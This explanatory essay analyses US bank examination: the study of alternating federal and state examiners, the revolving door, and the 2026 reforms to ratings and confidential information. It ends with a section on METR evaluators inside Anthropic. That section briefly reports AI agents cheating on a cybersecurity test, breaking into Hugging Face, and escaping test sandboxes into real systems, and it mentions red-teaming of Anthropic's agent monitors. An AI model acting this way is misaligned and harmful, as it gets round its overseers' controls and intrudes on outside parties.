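The study covers 6,626 banks and about 45,000 examinations from 1996 to 2010. Most of the banks were small, and most were outside the Federal Reserve System. These nonmember banks had average assets of $95 million in 1996. Federal and state examiners alternate only at banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination, so the study compares how they treat banks in good standing. At the start, about 2,200 banks were in a federal turn and about 2,500 in a state turn, and the two groups had similar capital, profits and ratings.

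### An imaginary bank over four examinations

The state and the FDIC take turns examining a small-town bank every 18 months. Its loans hardly change, and its files on some borrowers are always missing a little information.

| Examination | Examiner | Loans overdue | View of the thin files | Composite rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2001 | State | 2.0% | A minor point, raised in conversation | 1 |
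| July 2002 | FDIC | 2.1% | A sign of weak management | 2 |
| January 2004 | State | 2.0% | Improving | 1 |
| July 2005 | FDIC | 1.9% | Still a sign of weak management | 2 |

The FDIC's ratings are one point worse than the state's. But this bank alone can't show that the FDIC is stricter, because the bank's condition may actually have worsened before July 2002 and recovered before January 2004.

A second bank across the street might have the opposite schedule, so that the state examines it in July 2002. If a local slump caused the first bank's poor rating that month, the state should give the second bank a poor rating too. The slump then worsens both agencies' averages equally. Across thousands of banks on different schedules, the effects of such slumps largely cancel out, and any remaining gap comes from which agency does the examining. Agarwal and colleagues also compare each bank only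 with itself, so it doesn't matter if some banks are always weaker than others.

### The size of the gap

On average, federal examiners gave the same bank a composite rating 0.095 of a point worse than state examiners did, equivalent to rating about one bank in ten a full point worse and the rest the same. The gap was widest for management (0.119), where examiners have the most discretion, and narrowest for liquidity (0.057). The overall gap was still 0.081 after adjusting for differences in a bank's size, capital and profits from one turn to the next.

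The difference is easier to see in the ratings that changed.

| Change in composite rating | Number | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 5,946 | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 2,730 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 2,951 | 45% | 55% |

According to the paper's summary, federal examiners downgraded banks "almost twice as frequently" as state examiners. Based on the counts, the ratio is 1.6 for all downgrades and 2.2 for downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, which matter most to a bank.

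Banks also reported slightly more bad loans, slightly lower profits and slightly more capital in the months after a federal examination than after a state one, though their lending grew at the same pace. Some began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before a federal examination was due. If banks clean up their accounts for the stricter federal examiners, the measured gap in ratings understates how differently federal and state examiners would rate a bank that did not know which of them was coming.

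### Whose rating was right?

A gap between federal and state ratings shows that the examiners disagreed, and the federal ones may have been too harsh. The state supervisors' professional association, CSBS (2012), wrote to the economists about their first draft and rejected the "presumption in the paper that a harsher rating must be correct". It argued that state examiners understand local conditions and often get a bank to fix a problem without a downgrade. It also took offense at the suggestion that banks had captured its members, and pointed out that the largest banks, which had needed a taxpayer rescue, were under federal supervision.

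Agarwal and colleagues address the point about harshness by looking at later outcomes. The gap was about 40 percent wider in states where bank failures were one standard deviation more common. It was also wider in states where banks had repaid less of the government's 2008 rescue money and where the FDIC got less for the assets of failed banks. Individual banks that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners in the past were more likely to end up rated 4 or 5. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap raised that likelihood by 40 percent.

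This is fairly good evidence that the federal examiners were more accurate, but it has two weaknesses. A rating of 4 or 5 is itself an examiner's judgment, so a harsh federal examiner may have produced the outcome as well as predicted it. Bank failures don't have this problem, but a local slump can cause both failures and leniency, so banks might have failed just as often under stricter state examiners. The economists concede that their figures don't establish cause, and that a state with no troubled banks might be discouraging useful risks.

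They get around part of the problem by studying the moment when alternation began. Before then, a bank faced both state and federal examiners every time, and afterwards it faced federal examiners only every other time. Compared with similar national banks and thrifts, whose supervision had not changed, the alternating banks' ratings improved by 0.081 points and they reported fewer bad loans. Halving the federal examinations apparently made supervision milder. Showing that the banks had become riskier would require another measure.

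CSBS also complained that the economists had misunderstood how examinations work. It said that state and federal examiners share their conclusions, often attend each other's meetings with the bank, and in a joint examination must agree on the rating or issue separate reports. This description is fair, but it helps the economists' case, because such coordination should shrink the gap between state and federal ratings. The economists also got the same result when they left out the larger nonmember banks, where joint examinations were normal. CSBS had a stronger objection about upgrades. By its account, the first draft had found the FDIC more likely than the states to upgrade nonmember banks, while the 2013 draft reports the opposite. The claim that state examiners reversed federal downgrades is therefore less certain than the claim that they issued fewer downgrades themselves.

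The study can't show how lenient federal examiners are, because it uses them as the benchmark. They may also have deferred to banks, though less than state examiners did. The study also provides little direct evidence about resident examiners at the largest banks, since it covers small banks examined by visiting teams.

### Why state examiners were more lenient

Agarwal and colleagues tested explanations for the gap by looking at where it was widest. The table shows how much they estimate a typical difference in each condition widened it.

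| Condition | Gap between federal and state ratings |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment in the state | About 50% wider |
| A larger bank | About 30% wider |
| Fewer state examiners moving on to jobs in finance | About 25% wider |
| Slower growth in house prices | About 20% wider |
| Less of the state agency's budget spent on training | About 10% wider |

Unemployment was the most important factor in state examiners' leniency. The economists conclude that state examiners go easier on banks in hard times because they worry about local jobs and lending, while federal examiners care more about the banking system as a whole. This can happen without anyone offering a state examiner anything, but the bank benefits just as much as if someone had. The leniency also comes when the bank's loans are most likely to go bad.

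Examiners' skill also mattered. The gap was narrower in states with more experienced examiners and, though the evidence is weaker, in states that spent more on training. The number of examiners per bank made no difference.

The result for large banks has several possible explanations, which the data can't separate. State agencies charge banks fees in proportion to their assets, whereas the Federal Reserve and the FDIC don't charge for these examinations, so state examiners may be protecting their agencies' income, as critics suspected the OTS of doing at Washington Mutual. The result could also arise because large banks employ more people, can switch charters more easily, or are harder to understand.

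The revolving door was the explanation with the least support. If examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for banks, more of them should have later taken bank jobs in the most lenient states. The economists traced examiners' careers through online CVs and found that fewer examiners in lenient states did so. State-level measures of corruption, such as convictions of officials, had no clear relation to leniency.

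This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the economists also treat the number of examiners hired by financial firms as a sign of how good a state's examiners are. A state with capable examiners may lose many of them to banks and still rate strictly, even if the prospect of a job makes some of them more lenient. The comparison shows only that skill affects ratings more than the prospect of a job does, if that prospect has any effect. The summary of the first draft, Agarwal and colleagues (2012), said that capture could explain some of the differences between states, but the published version, *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), reported "no support for regulator self-interest", including revolving doors. That wording is a little too strong, since fees are one possible reason for the leniency toward large banks.

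### Favors or schooling

There are two rival accounts of how the prospect of a job in banking affects examiners. In one, examiners are lenient with banks, which later reward them with jobs. In the other, banks want to hire people who know the rules thoroughly and can tell what a supervisor will object to, so examiners improve their prospects by being strict and skilled. Zheng's law article *The revolving door* describes a growing number of studies that either find no conclusive evidence of capture or find that the revolving door makes regulators more aggressive.

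Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) tested the two accounts against each other in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. They used the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for a US banking agency to follow their job moves from 1988 to 2013, and counted the severe enforcement orders each federal agency issued in each state and year. When enforcement was strict, slightly more people left for the private sector and many more joined the agencies. If examiners traded leniency for jobs, fewer should have left. The researchers interpret this to mean that people join to learn the rules when they are being enforced, and leave to sell what they have learned.

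A simpler explanation for the arrivals is that agencies both issue more orders and hire more staff when banks are in trouble. The small rise in departures counts against the exchange of favors, but it was measured for whole agencies, and an agency could issue many orders in a year when one of its examiners went easy on a future employer. Many of the people in the sample may never have examined a bank, since well over half of the profiles came from the Federal Reserve, which also runs monetary policy. Lucca and colleagues call their own test "admittedly naïve".

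Their data are more reliable on how long people stay. About 88 percent of those who joined an agency in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with about 64 percent who joined two decades later. People with graduate degrees left about two years sooner than others. Sheila Bair, the former FDIC chairman, wanted to close the revolving door with a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. The early departures add weight to GAO's warning that career restrictions shrink the pool of talent, and in the rotation study, states with better-trained and more experienced examiners were stricter.

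Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied executives at US financial firms from 2001 to 2015, when the number of former regulators among each firm's top executives rose by 24 percent. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites their count that 31 percent of 994 listed financial firms had at least one former regulator among their senior executives or directors. Shive and Forster report that a firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to its industry on the day it announced hiring a former regulator, and by 0.8 percent if the hire was a director or one of the top three executives.

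Share prices don't show which account is right, because investors would welcome a former regulator who brought either expertise or influence. The change in risk is more informative. In the quarter after the hire, measures of the firm's risk fell and its risk management increased, especially when the new hire came from an agency that supervises banks for soundness. A firm that had hired someone to get lenient supervision would more likely have taken more risk. Some firms may already have decided to become safer and hired a former regulator as part of that plan, but that too would be hiring for skill.

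Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang find that regulators who move between government and industry issue more enforcement actions and handle more complicated rules than colleagues who don't. This fits the schooling account, but agencies may instead be giving the hardest work to their most capable staff, whom firms also want to hire.

The prospect of a private job could still be harmful. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) describes a study of federal pay records from 2004 to 2021. Officials whose salaries reach a threshold ($172,400 in 2021) face restrictions on their work after leaving government. In 33 agencies, including financial regulators, suspiciously many employees earned just under that amount. Some officials evidently accept lower pay to keep their future job options open, though the records don't show whether they also treat firms more gently.

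Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that the schooling account has its own drawback. If knowledge of complicated rules makes examiners employable, they gain from making the rules more complicated. The benefits of hiring them may also go mainly to the biggest banks. Brezis and Cariolle found that, among the 20 largest diversified US banks, the top five were more likely to hire the regulators with the most valuable knowledge and contacts. They argue that this gives those banks unequal influence, which could happen even if every examiner had been strict while in office.

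Researchers disagree about the revolving door partly because they study different agencies and different kinds of job. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports that 298 of the S&P 500 companies had at least one former government official among their leaders, and that scholars' conclusions vary with the agency and the job. The most direct test for bank examiners would compare the rating an examiner gave a future employer with the rating the next examiner gave the same bank. Alternating examinations would make that comparison possible, but researchers would need examiners' names as well as confidential ratings.

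### A district without examiners

If examiners are sometimes lenient and know less than the banks they examine, their visits may not achieve much. The ideal test would remove examiners from some banks and leave the rules unchanged, and something close to that happened by accident in the 1980s.

At the time, regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised thrifts. The bank responsible for several states, including Arkansas and Texas, was ordered to move from Little Rock to Dallas "as rapidly as possible", according to slides by Kandrac and Schlusche, two Federal Reserve economists. Most of its supervisory staff quit rather than move. Only 11 employees remained, two of them field agents, and finding replacements took years. In 1986 Washington sent 250 staff from other districts for six weeks. They did more than three times as many examinations as the district had done in all of 1985, and for many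 thrifts it was the first thorough one in two or three years, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*.

In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found that the district's thrifts made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital while the examiners were missing. The thrifts also became more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

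In a 2018 draft, Kandrac and Schlusche found no such pattern at similar institutions that answered to a different supervisor, which suggests that trouble in the region's heavily oil-dependent economy was not the cause. The timing also points to the examiners, because the thrifts stopped adding risk once the staff from other districts had arrived, according to the paper's 2017 version.

The thrifts' examination reports were confidential, so examiners can restrain a bank without publicity. But the experiment compares ordinary supervision with almost none, so it doesn't show how much protection lenient examiners provide. The examiners who ended the risk-taking in 1986 were also new to the thrifts they examined, so the kind of distance that rotation is meant to create may have helped them, along with their numbers.

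## The complaint that secrecy protects harsh examiners

Thrifts took bigger risks when their examiners left Little Rock, so some supervision is better than none. But in 2026 bankers, and the officials then running the US banking agencies, argued that examiners focused too much on paperwork and gave sound banks lower ratings because of it. They saw secrecy as part of the problem, because a bank that thinks its examiner is wrong can't say so in public. Capture would make examiners too lenient, but these critics thought examiners were too harsh and that nobody was restraining them.

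### A judgment the bank can't dispute in public

Suppose an examiner lowers a profitable bank's composite rating from 2 to 3 because its written policies are out of date and its committees keep poor minutes. The bank now faces the higher costs and the limits on growth and mergers that come with a 3. Even if its managers think the rating is absurd, they are not allowed to show it to a reporter, a member of Congress or another bank. If the rating comes up in a lawsuit, the agency, not the bank, holds the privilege over it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) points out that banks can publicly challenge many other regulatory actions, but generally not their ratings.

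An examiner risks little by being strict about paperwork, because the file will contain a warning if the bank fails. If the bank survives, it alone has paid for the new policies, the consultants and the lost business, and nobody outside asks whether the examiner's demands were worth the expense. Each bank sees only its own reports, so it can't show that a competitor with equally poor meeting minutes got a satisfactory rating of 2.

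Downgrades slow bank lending. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which the agencies agree on common standards, cites two studies of this effect in its proposal to revise the CAMELS ratings. According to FFIEC (2026), Kupiec and colleagues found in 2017 that lending grew substantially more slowly at downgraded banks, and Kiser and colleagues found in 2016 that small banks downgraded during the financial crisis expanded their business loans less than banks that kept healthy ratings. But a downgrade is partly meant to slow a weak bank down. The studies show that ratings affect lending, which makes a mistaken rating harmful, but they don't show how many ratings were mistaken.

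The agencies also analyzed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and concluded that the management rating had influenced the composite more than any other component, particularly in recent years. Banks take this as proof that examiners give management too much weight, but it could also mean that bad managers are the best early sign of trouble. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, is cited in ABA Banking Journal as thinking that examiners have marked management down for faults they had already counted under other components. If so, the management rating would move with the composite even if it had little influence of its own.

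### Who makes the complaint, and who answers it

Gould shares the complaint with the other two heads of federal bank supervision, Michelle Bowman at the Federal Reserve and Travis Hill at the FDIC. Bowman told a House committee in June 2026 that a review of open supervisory findings had turned up many that addressed "procedural or documentation deficiencies", according to Starling Insights' *US Fed's Bowman Testifies on Supervisory and Regulatory Priorities* (2026). The findings are confidential, so outsiders can't check how many she meant or how trivial they were. A finding that sounds procedural can still matter, as the one about untested emergency funding at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) did.

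The American Bankers Association (ABA), the industry's main lobby, has long asked for ratings that depend less on policies and procedures. The American Action Forum (2026), a think tank, describes the problem as examiner overreach and doubts that new rules will fix it unless supervisors' habits change too. Among legal writers, Gannon, Steele and Tahyar come closest to making the complaint. They allow that supervisors working in secret may pursue their own aims at the banks' expense.

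The OCC has let banks appeal important supervisory decisions since 1993, as OCC (2026) recounts in a February proposal to revise the process, so critics go too far if they call examiners unreviewable. But these appeals stay inside the agency, and the bank is still supervised by the examiners it has accused of a mistake. An appeal can also correct one rating without other banks or Congress learning that examiners keep making the same error.

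Other experts think the greater danger is still leniency. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, argues that less scrutiny of management would make regulators miss clear signs of future problems. State regulators hold a middle position. Charles Cooper, who chairs the council's committee of state supervisors, supported publishing the proposal but insisted that ratings must still reflect how well a bank manages its computer systems, legal compliance and operations, because serious weaknesses there can cause a bank to fail (Mondaq, 2026).

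### The measures of 2026

The agencies acted on the complaint in four main measures. In October 2026 the first three were still proposals.

| Measure | Issued | Status | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CAMELS definitions | May 2026 | Comments closed on 17 August | Takes part through the council, which Bowman chairs |
| FDIC rule on sharing confidential supervisory information (CSI) | June 2026 | Comments closed on 5 October | Last updated its own CSI rules in 2020 |
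| OCC rule on sharing CSI | August 2026 | Comments closed on 5 October | As above |
| OCC and FDIC rule on findings and orders | August 2026 | Final, with effect from 2 November | Similar standards in guidance, revised in April 2026 |

Bowman said in a speech on 6 October that work on ratings was still under way, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). In January she had argued that defining CSI too broadly stops banks from coordinating and sharing risk in ways that would make them safer (Mondaq, 2026). She has also repeatedly suggested that the Federal Reserve reconsider its own rules.

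### What would change in a CAMELS rating

Under the proposal, examiners would no longer give management "special consideration" when they set the composite. They could still weigh some components more heavily than others, but "material financial risks" would have to dominate.

The proposal also raises the bar for a bad management rating. Examiners would generally give a 3 or worse only if weak risk management results in material financial risk. There are three other grounds: unreliable financial or regulatory reporting, failure to safeguard assets, and significant breaches of law. Three factors would disappear from the list that examiners consider:

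- how deep the management team is and who would succeed its leaders;
- how it responds to recommendations from auditors and supervisors;
- whether it is willing to serve the legitimate banking needs of its community.

Reviews of special subjects, such as computer systems, money laundering and consumer protection, now often count toward the management rating. They would count only if they affected the bank's overall financial condition, revealed a material financial risk or found significant lawbreaking.

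An imaginary bank with $2 billion in assets shows the difference. It has far more capital than the law requires, steady profits, plenty of cash and borrowers who pay on time. Examiners rate its capital 1 and its asset quality, earnings, liquidity and market risk 2. But its chief executive has run it for 25 years without preparing a successor. Its internal audits are a year late, and its software is old. Examiners have twice asked the managers for a better way to track the bank's loans to property developers, and the managers have done nothing.

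| | Current system | Proposed system |
|---|---|---|
| No successor | Counts against management | No longer a listed factor |
| Two ignored requests | Count against management | No longer a listed factor |
| Old software | Often counts against management | Counts only if the financial or legal consequences are serious |
| Late audits | Count against management | Still count, but support a 3 only on one of the grounds above |
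| Management rating | 3 | 2 |
| Composite rating | Probably 3 | 2 |

The current composite rating is probably a 3. The special consideration given to management and the rule of thumb that Tahyar reports both point to a 3, but the published definitions would also allow a 2.

Now suppose the loans to developers are four times the bank's capital. Under the proposed system, an examiner could argue that poor tracking of so large an exposure results in material financial risk, and could still give a 3 for both management and the composite. The test refers to risk, so the examiner would not have to wait for losses. But the managers would reply that every borrower is paying, the same answer that protected Washington Mutual's rating for years.

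A composite of 4 would be even harder to justify. The proposed definition requires "deficient" financial performance, which a profitable bank does not have. But the council's explanation seems to allow a 4 when weak risk management creates material financial risk. The final text would need to specify which applies.

### The case for the new ratings and the case against

Hill says a bank's controls would still matter under the proposal, but it would focus mainly on the financial risks most relevant to the bank's safety. SVB gives him some support, because examiners there put off a full examination of interest-rate risk. The proposed liquidity section refers to confirmed access to emergency funding, and under the market-risk section, examiners would look at the bank's expected earnings from interest. Examiners who took those instructions seriously might have lowered SVB's ratings for liquidity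 and market risk sooner.

The strongest objection also comes from SVB. Supervisors downgraded it to 3 in August 2022 because of management alone, having rated every other component 2. The council asked commenters whether a rating like that should be "rare" and need additional justification. Such a rule would have given the officials who delayed SVB's downgrade another reason to wait.

Washington Mutual's history also makes it hard to defend removing responsiveness from the list of factors. The best evidence that its managers would not fix the lending was that they had failed to do so after several examinations. A bank that ignores its examiners may have reasonably decided that the request was pointless, as the critics of overreach would say, but an examiner who can't count the refusal as evidence has to prove the danger from scratch each time.

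FFIEC concedes that managers might neglect controls that no longer affect their rating, and that delayed repairs could lead to losses. It also cites research by Correia and colleagues (2025) showing that the present ratings have predicted bank failures better than balance sheets alone. It expects these drawbacks to be modest. But if the composite rating depended less on management and more on financial figures, examiners would add less to what anyone can work out from the published accounts, and the agencies would have less reason to keep the rating secret.

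Campbell (2026) reports in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* that both supporters and opponents of the proposal, including banks, credit unions and supervisors, objected that it doesn't say what "material financial risk" means in law. Without a definition, a strict examiner could find such a risk almost anywhere, and a determined bank could deny that any existed until it had lost money.

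### Who could read the secret papers

The FDIC and OCC proposals on CSI would let a bank share its examination reports and ratings with more people without asking first. Currently, an FDIC-supervised bank has to apply in writing and show good cause, and the agency has 20 working days to respond. The table combines Morrison Foerster's and Mondaq's accounts of the two proposals.

| Recipient | FDIC proposal | OCC proposal |
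|---|---|---|
| The bank's own directors, lawyers and auditors | Yes | Existing exceptions cover them |
| Affiliated companies | Yes | Yes |
| Service providers, such as consultants and technology firms | Yes | Yes |
| Candidates for senior executive posts | Yes, once they have a job offer | Yes |
| Possible merger partners | Generally three in five years before a deal is signed | Three for each deal or series of deals |
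| A merger partner's investment bankers | No | Apparently yes, if based in the US |
| Trade associations and certain nonprofits | No, but the FDIC asked whether to add them | Yes, for a specific project with a time limit |
| Reporters, ordinary investors, depositors and members of Congress | No | No |

Most outside recipients would have to sign a confidentiality agreement. The FDIC's version forbids them to pass the information on and lets the agency sue to enforce the agreement. ABA Banking Journal wrote that the OCC would let banks "publicly share" the information, which is misleading because each permission covers only a named group. The OCC (2026) says it must keep the material from the public to preserve the "candid information exchange" that supervision depends on. This is the traditional argument from candor, and the agency offers no new evidence for it.

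Officials could still release information to others at their discretion. The FDIC lists eight considerations for such decisions, including how the recipient intends to use the information, the burden on the agency and the risk to financial stability. The list is not exhaustive, but it doesn't include the public's interest in judging the FDIC's own examiners.

Senator Bill Hagerty had asked the agencies to go further and let banks show CSI in confidence to members of Congress. Neither proposal would let banks do this on their own initiative, so a senator who thinks examiners are too harsh or too soft would still have to get CSI from the agency or through a formal inquiry.

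The permission for trade associations comes closest to answering the complaint of overreach. An association could collect findings from many banks, remove the names and show that examiners in one region kept citing a fault that examiners elsewhere ignored. OCC (2026) would let outsiders measure part of the agency's work for the first time. But the banks would decide what to hand over, and those with unreasonable examiners would gladly contribute their reports while those with lenient ones would have no reason to. The resulting studies could show much harshness and almost no leniency, even if leniency were more common.

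Sharing ratings with merger partners may be less voluntary than it looks. Once banks are free to show their ratings, a buyer can ask for them and infer a bad rating from a refusal. Prescott's theory predicts this pressure, and in 2005 the agencies stopped insurers from exerting it. The OCC's proposal would forbid the parties to mention CSI in the merger contract. This would prevent them from tying the price to the rating, but a buyer could still abandon the deal.

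Community bankers had lobbied for wider sharing, and their trade group, the ICBA, called the FDIC's proposal "ICBA-advocated" (ICBA, 2026). State regulators worried that a bank might mistake a state agency's confidential information for the FDIC's and disclose it too (CSBS, 2026). On 6 October the ABA asked the agencies to coordinate so that banks would not face different disclosure requirements, ABA Banking Journal reported.

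### The e-mails stolen from the OCC

In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had gained access to the e-mails of some of its executives and employees, which included highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks it supervised. Banks could be prosecuted for disclosing such information themselves.

A breach weakens the argument that secrecy encourages banks to be candid. A bank that fears exposure has the same reason to hold back whether a regulator publishes its secrets or a hacker steals them, but theft doesn't let the public see anything.

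In July 2026 the OCC and other banking agencies announced a "coordinated approach" to handling sensitive information used in examinations, according to ABA Banking Journal. Gould told a House committee in December 2026 that the OCC had hired new heads of technology and information security, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. The coordinated approach addresses the security of what banks hand over, not whether the public should see what examiners conclude. Better security would, if anything, strengthen the case for candor in private. But the OCC's own proposal on CSI would weaken security, because someone could steal an examination report from any consultant or merger partner who receives it.

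### Fewer findings

Agencies had completed only one measure, the rule on findings and orders. Crowell & Moring expect the rule's narrower test for "matters requiring attention" (MRAs) to turn most findings into observations, which require neither a plan of action nor a report to the bank's board.

An examiner can't turn an observation into an MRA just because the bank ignored it, but may use the facts behind it to support a lower rating. The CAMELS proposal would narrow that option. Each measure looks moderate alone, but together they are considerably stronger. If both applied, a bank could disregard an observation, and doing so would neither justify a finding nor be a listed reason for a worse management rating.

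The OCC's new manual also requires examiners to close an MRA once they have checked the bank's repair, without waiting to see whether it lasts. This would remove a burden that banks had reason to complain about, but it also makes it easier to close a finding too early, as examiners did at Wells Fargo. As a partial safeguard, examiners must label repeat findings, which can lead to stronger action. Examiners now need specified grounds and a senior official's approval to order a bank to search its old files for past errors.

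The rule could make supervision harsher in some cases. Examiners can issue an MRA for a violation of banking law without proving financial harm, so they may start to describe weak controls as violations, and violations can lead to fines. In September the OCC proposed adding to its regulations the agencies' promise to cite only substantive violations, but the FDIC did not join the proposal.

State supervisors had asked the two agencies to wait for the Federal Reserve, but the agencies declined. The Federal Reserve's guidance limits MRAs to faults with a "significant probability of significant harm". A later vice chair could withdraw this guidance more easily than the other agencies could repeal their rule. State agencies haven't changed their standards, so a state examiner may write a formal finding where a federal one makes only an observation. Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners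 were stricter than state examiners between 1996 and 2010. Repeating their study after the rule takes effect could show whether state examiners have become the stricter ones.

### Harsh and lenient at the same bank

The two complaints are compatible, and the cases contain both. A bank could be right that its examiners made too many demands, even if its customers were also right that the examiners had let it do as it liked. The OTS took formal action against Washington Mutual over money laundering but none over its lending. At Wells Fargo, the examiners who might have tested the sales complaints were busy with enforcement orders on other subjects.

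Seru attributes the delay at SVB to examiners being blamed for acting wrongly but seldom for waiting, and this can account for both. An examiner takes a risk by challenging a profitable bank's strategy. A missing document is easy to prove, and the bank can supply it without changing how it makes money. Cautious examiners would therefore write many findings about documents and few about strategy. Banks would experience this as harassment, even though their most dangerous decisions went unchallenged.

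Bowman treats both faults as real in her own reforms. She wants fewer findings about procedure. But in October she also announced that the Federal Reserve would put supervision under five regional leaders, partly because its many committees had delayed action and made it unclear who was responsible. The examiners will stay where they are and keep supervising the same banks.

If excessive paperwork and excessive patience have the same cause, a rule that only removes findings about paperwork may not lead to more findings about strategy. Such a rule frees examiners' time, which would have helped at Wells Fargo. But examiners who were afraid of being wrong about a large risk would still be afraid, and under the CAMELS proposal they would need more proof before a downgrade.

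Wider private sharing helps with overreach more than with capture. A bank could get advice from people who have seen other banks' findings, and its trade association could take a documented complaint to the OCC. An outsider who suspected that an examiner had been too lenient would gain almost nothing, because the bank would choose who read the findings and those readers would have promised to keep them confidential. A merger partner with its own money at risk might read them skeptically, but it could not warn depositors.

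One provision in the proposals could eventually help outsiders detect capture. Both agencies would generally lift the special restrictions on information more than 25 years old. If the agencies had kept the files and the names, researchers might then test directly whether examiners were lenient with banks that later hired them, though they would have to wait until 2051 to study an examination done in 2026.

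## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators continuing access comparable to an employee's. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. He made the proposal in an essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), citing as a precedent the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. He said Anthropic would provide this access whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC (2026).

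The pledge followed several incidents with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Claude models escaped supposedly sealed test environments and got into real organizations' systems. All of this happened during testing, so an outsider who examined only finished products would have been unlikely to notice it.

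### METR's earlier work

Anthropic's most important evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and others for years. It relies on donations. METR's *Featured Research* states that it takes no payment for assessing risks, although AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units they use to measure usage. CNBC reports that METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

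Before 2026 and for much of that year, METR worked under tighter limits. When it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September, it looked at whether the model could speed up AI research. Its summary did not cover whether the model follows its developers' intentions. Anthropic had a chance to review and edit that summary, and METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide.

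METR also reviewed the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used, and METR thought the survey's sample size, wording and level of detail made the results poor evidence of risk. METR published this criticism months before it got employee-like access. METR also says that one of its staff spent three weeks in March attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

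### Six evaluators with employee-like access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, according to a Reuters story in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except on certain subjects, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports.

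Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, adds that the team is walled off from the rest of METR. This protects Anthropic's secrets but probably also makes it harder for METR's other researchers to catch a mistake, because they can't see the same evidence.

Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who decides on publication |
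|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Middle | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions that it may dispute in public |
| Highest | About as much as an employee | Much the same as in the middle tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is in the lowest. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

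Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and safety practices, but it has the right to redact information that falls into narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

News reports disagree about those categories. An early version of the Reuters report, carried by CNA, lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as open to redaction. The later version and Infobae say Anthropic's staff can't share any of the three with METR. Boero reports that Anthropic sometimes shares architectural details after an approval, so both descriptions may be partly right for that category. Redaction would limit METR less than a ban on sharing, because evaluators who have read the material can still take it into account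 and warn readers that a piece is missing. If they never see it, they may not realize that it matters.

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A third party that holds such information also has to protect it. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public AI models and had later probed its systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

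The terms were negotiated. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that AI companies allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Under the terms Anthropic announced, METR can describe the scope of its work and comment on redactions, which meets at least part of the last request.

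Anthropic compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners but, according to Boero, admitted that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike a bank examiner, METR can publish its conclusions. But METR depends on Anthropic for its access, whereas examiners have a statutory right to see a bank's records. A month before the terms were public, the critic SE Gyges objected that Anthropic would be able to revoke any authority METR had.

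### The report of 5 November

Three weeks after that announcement, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. If each model helps build the next one faster, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared safeguards.

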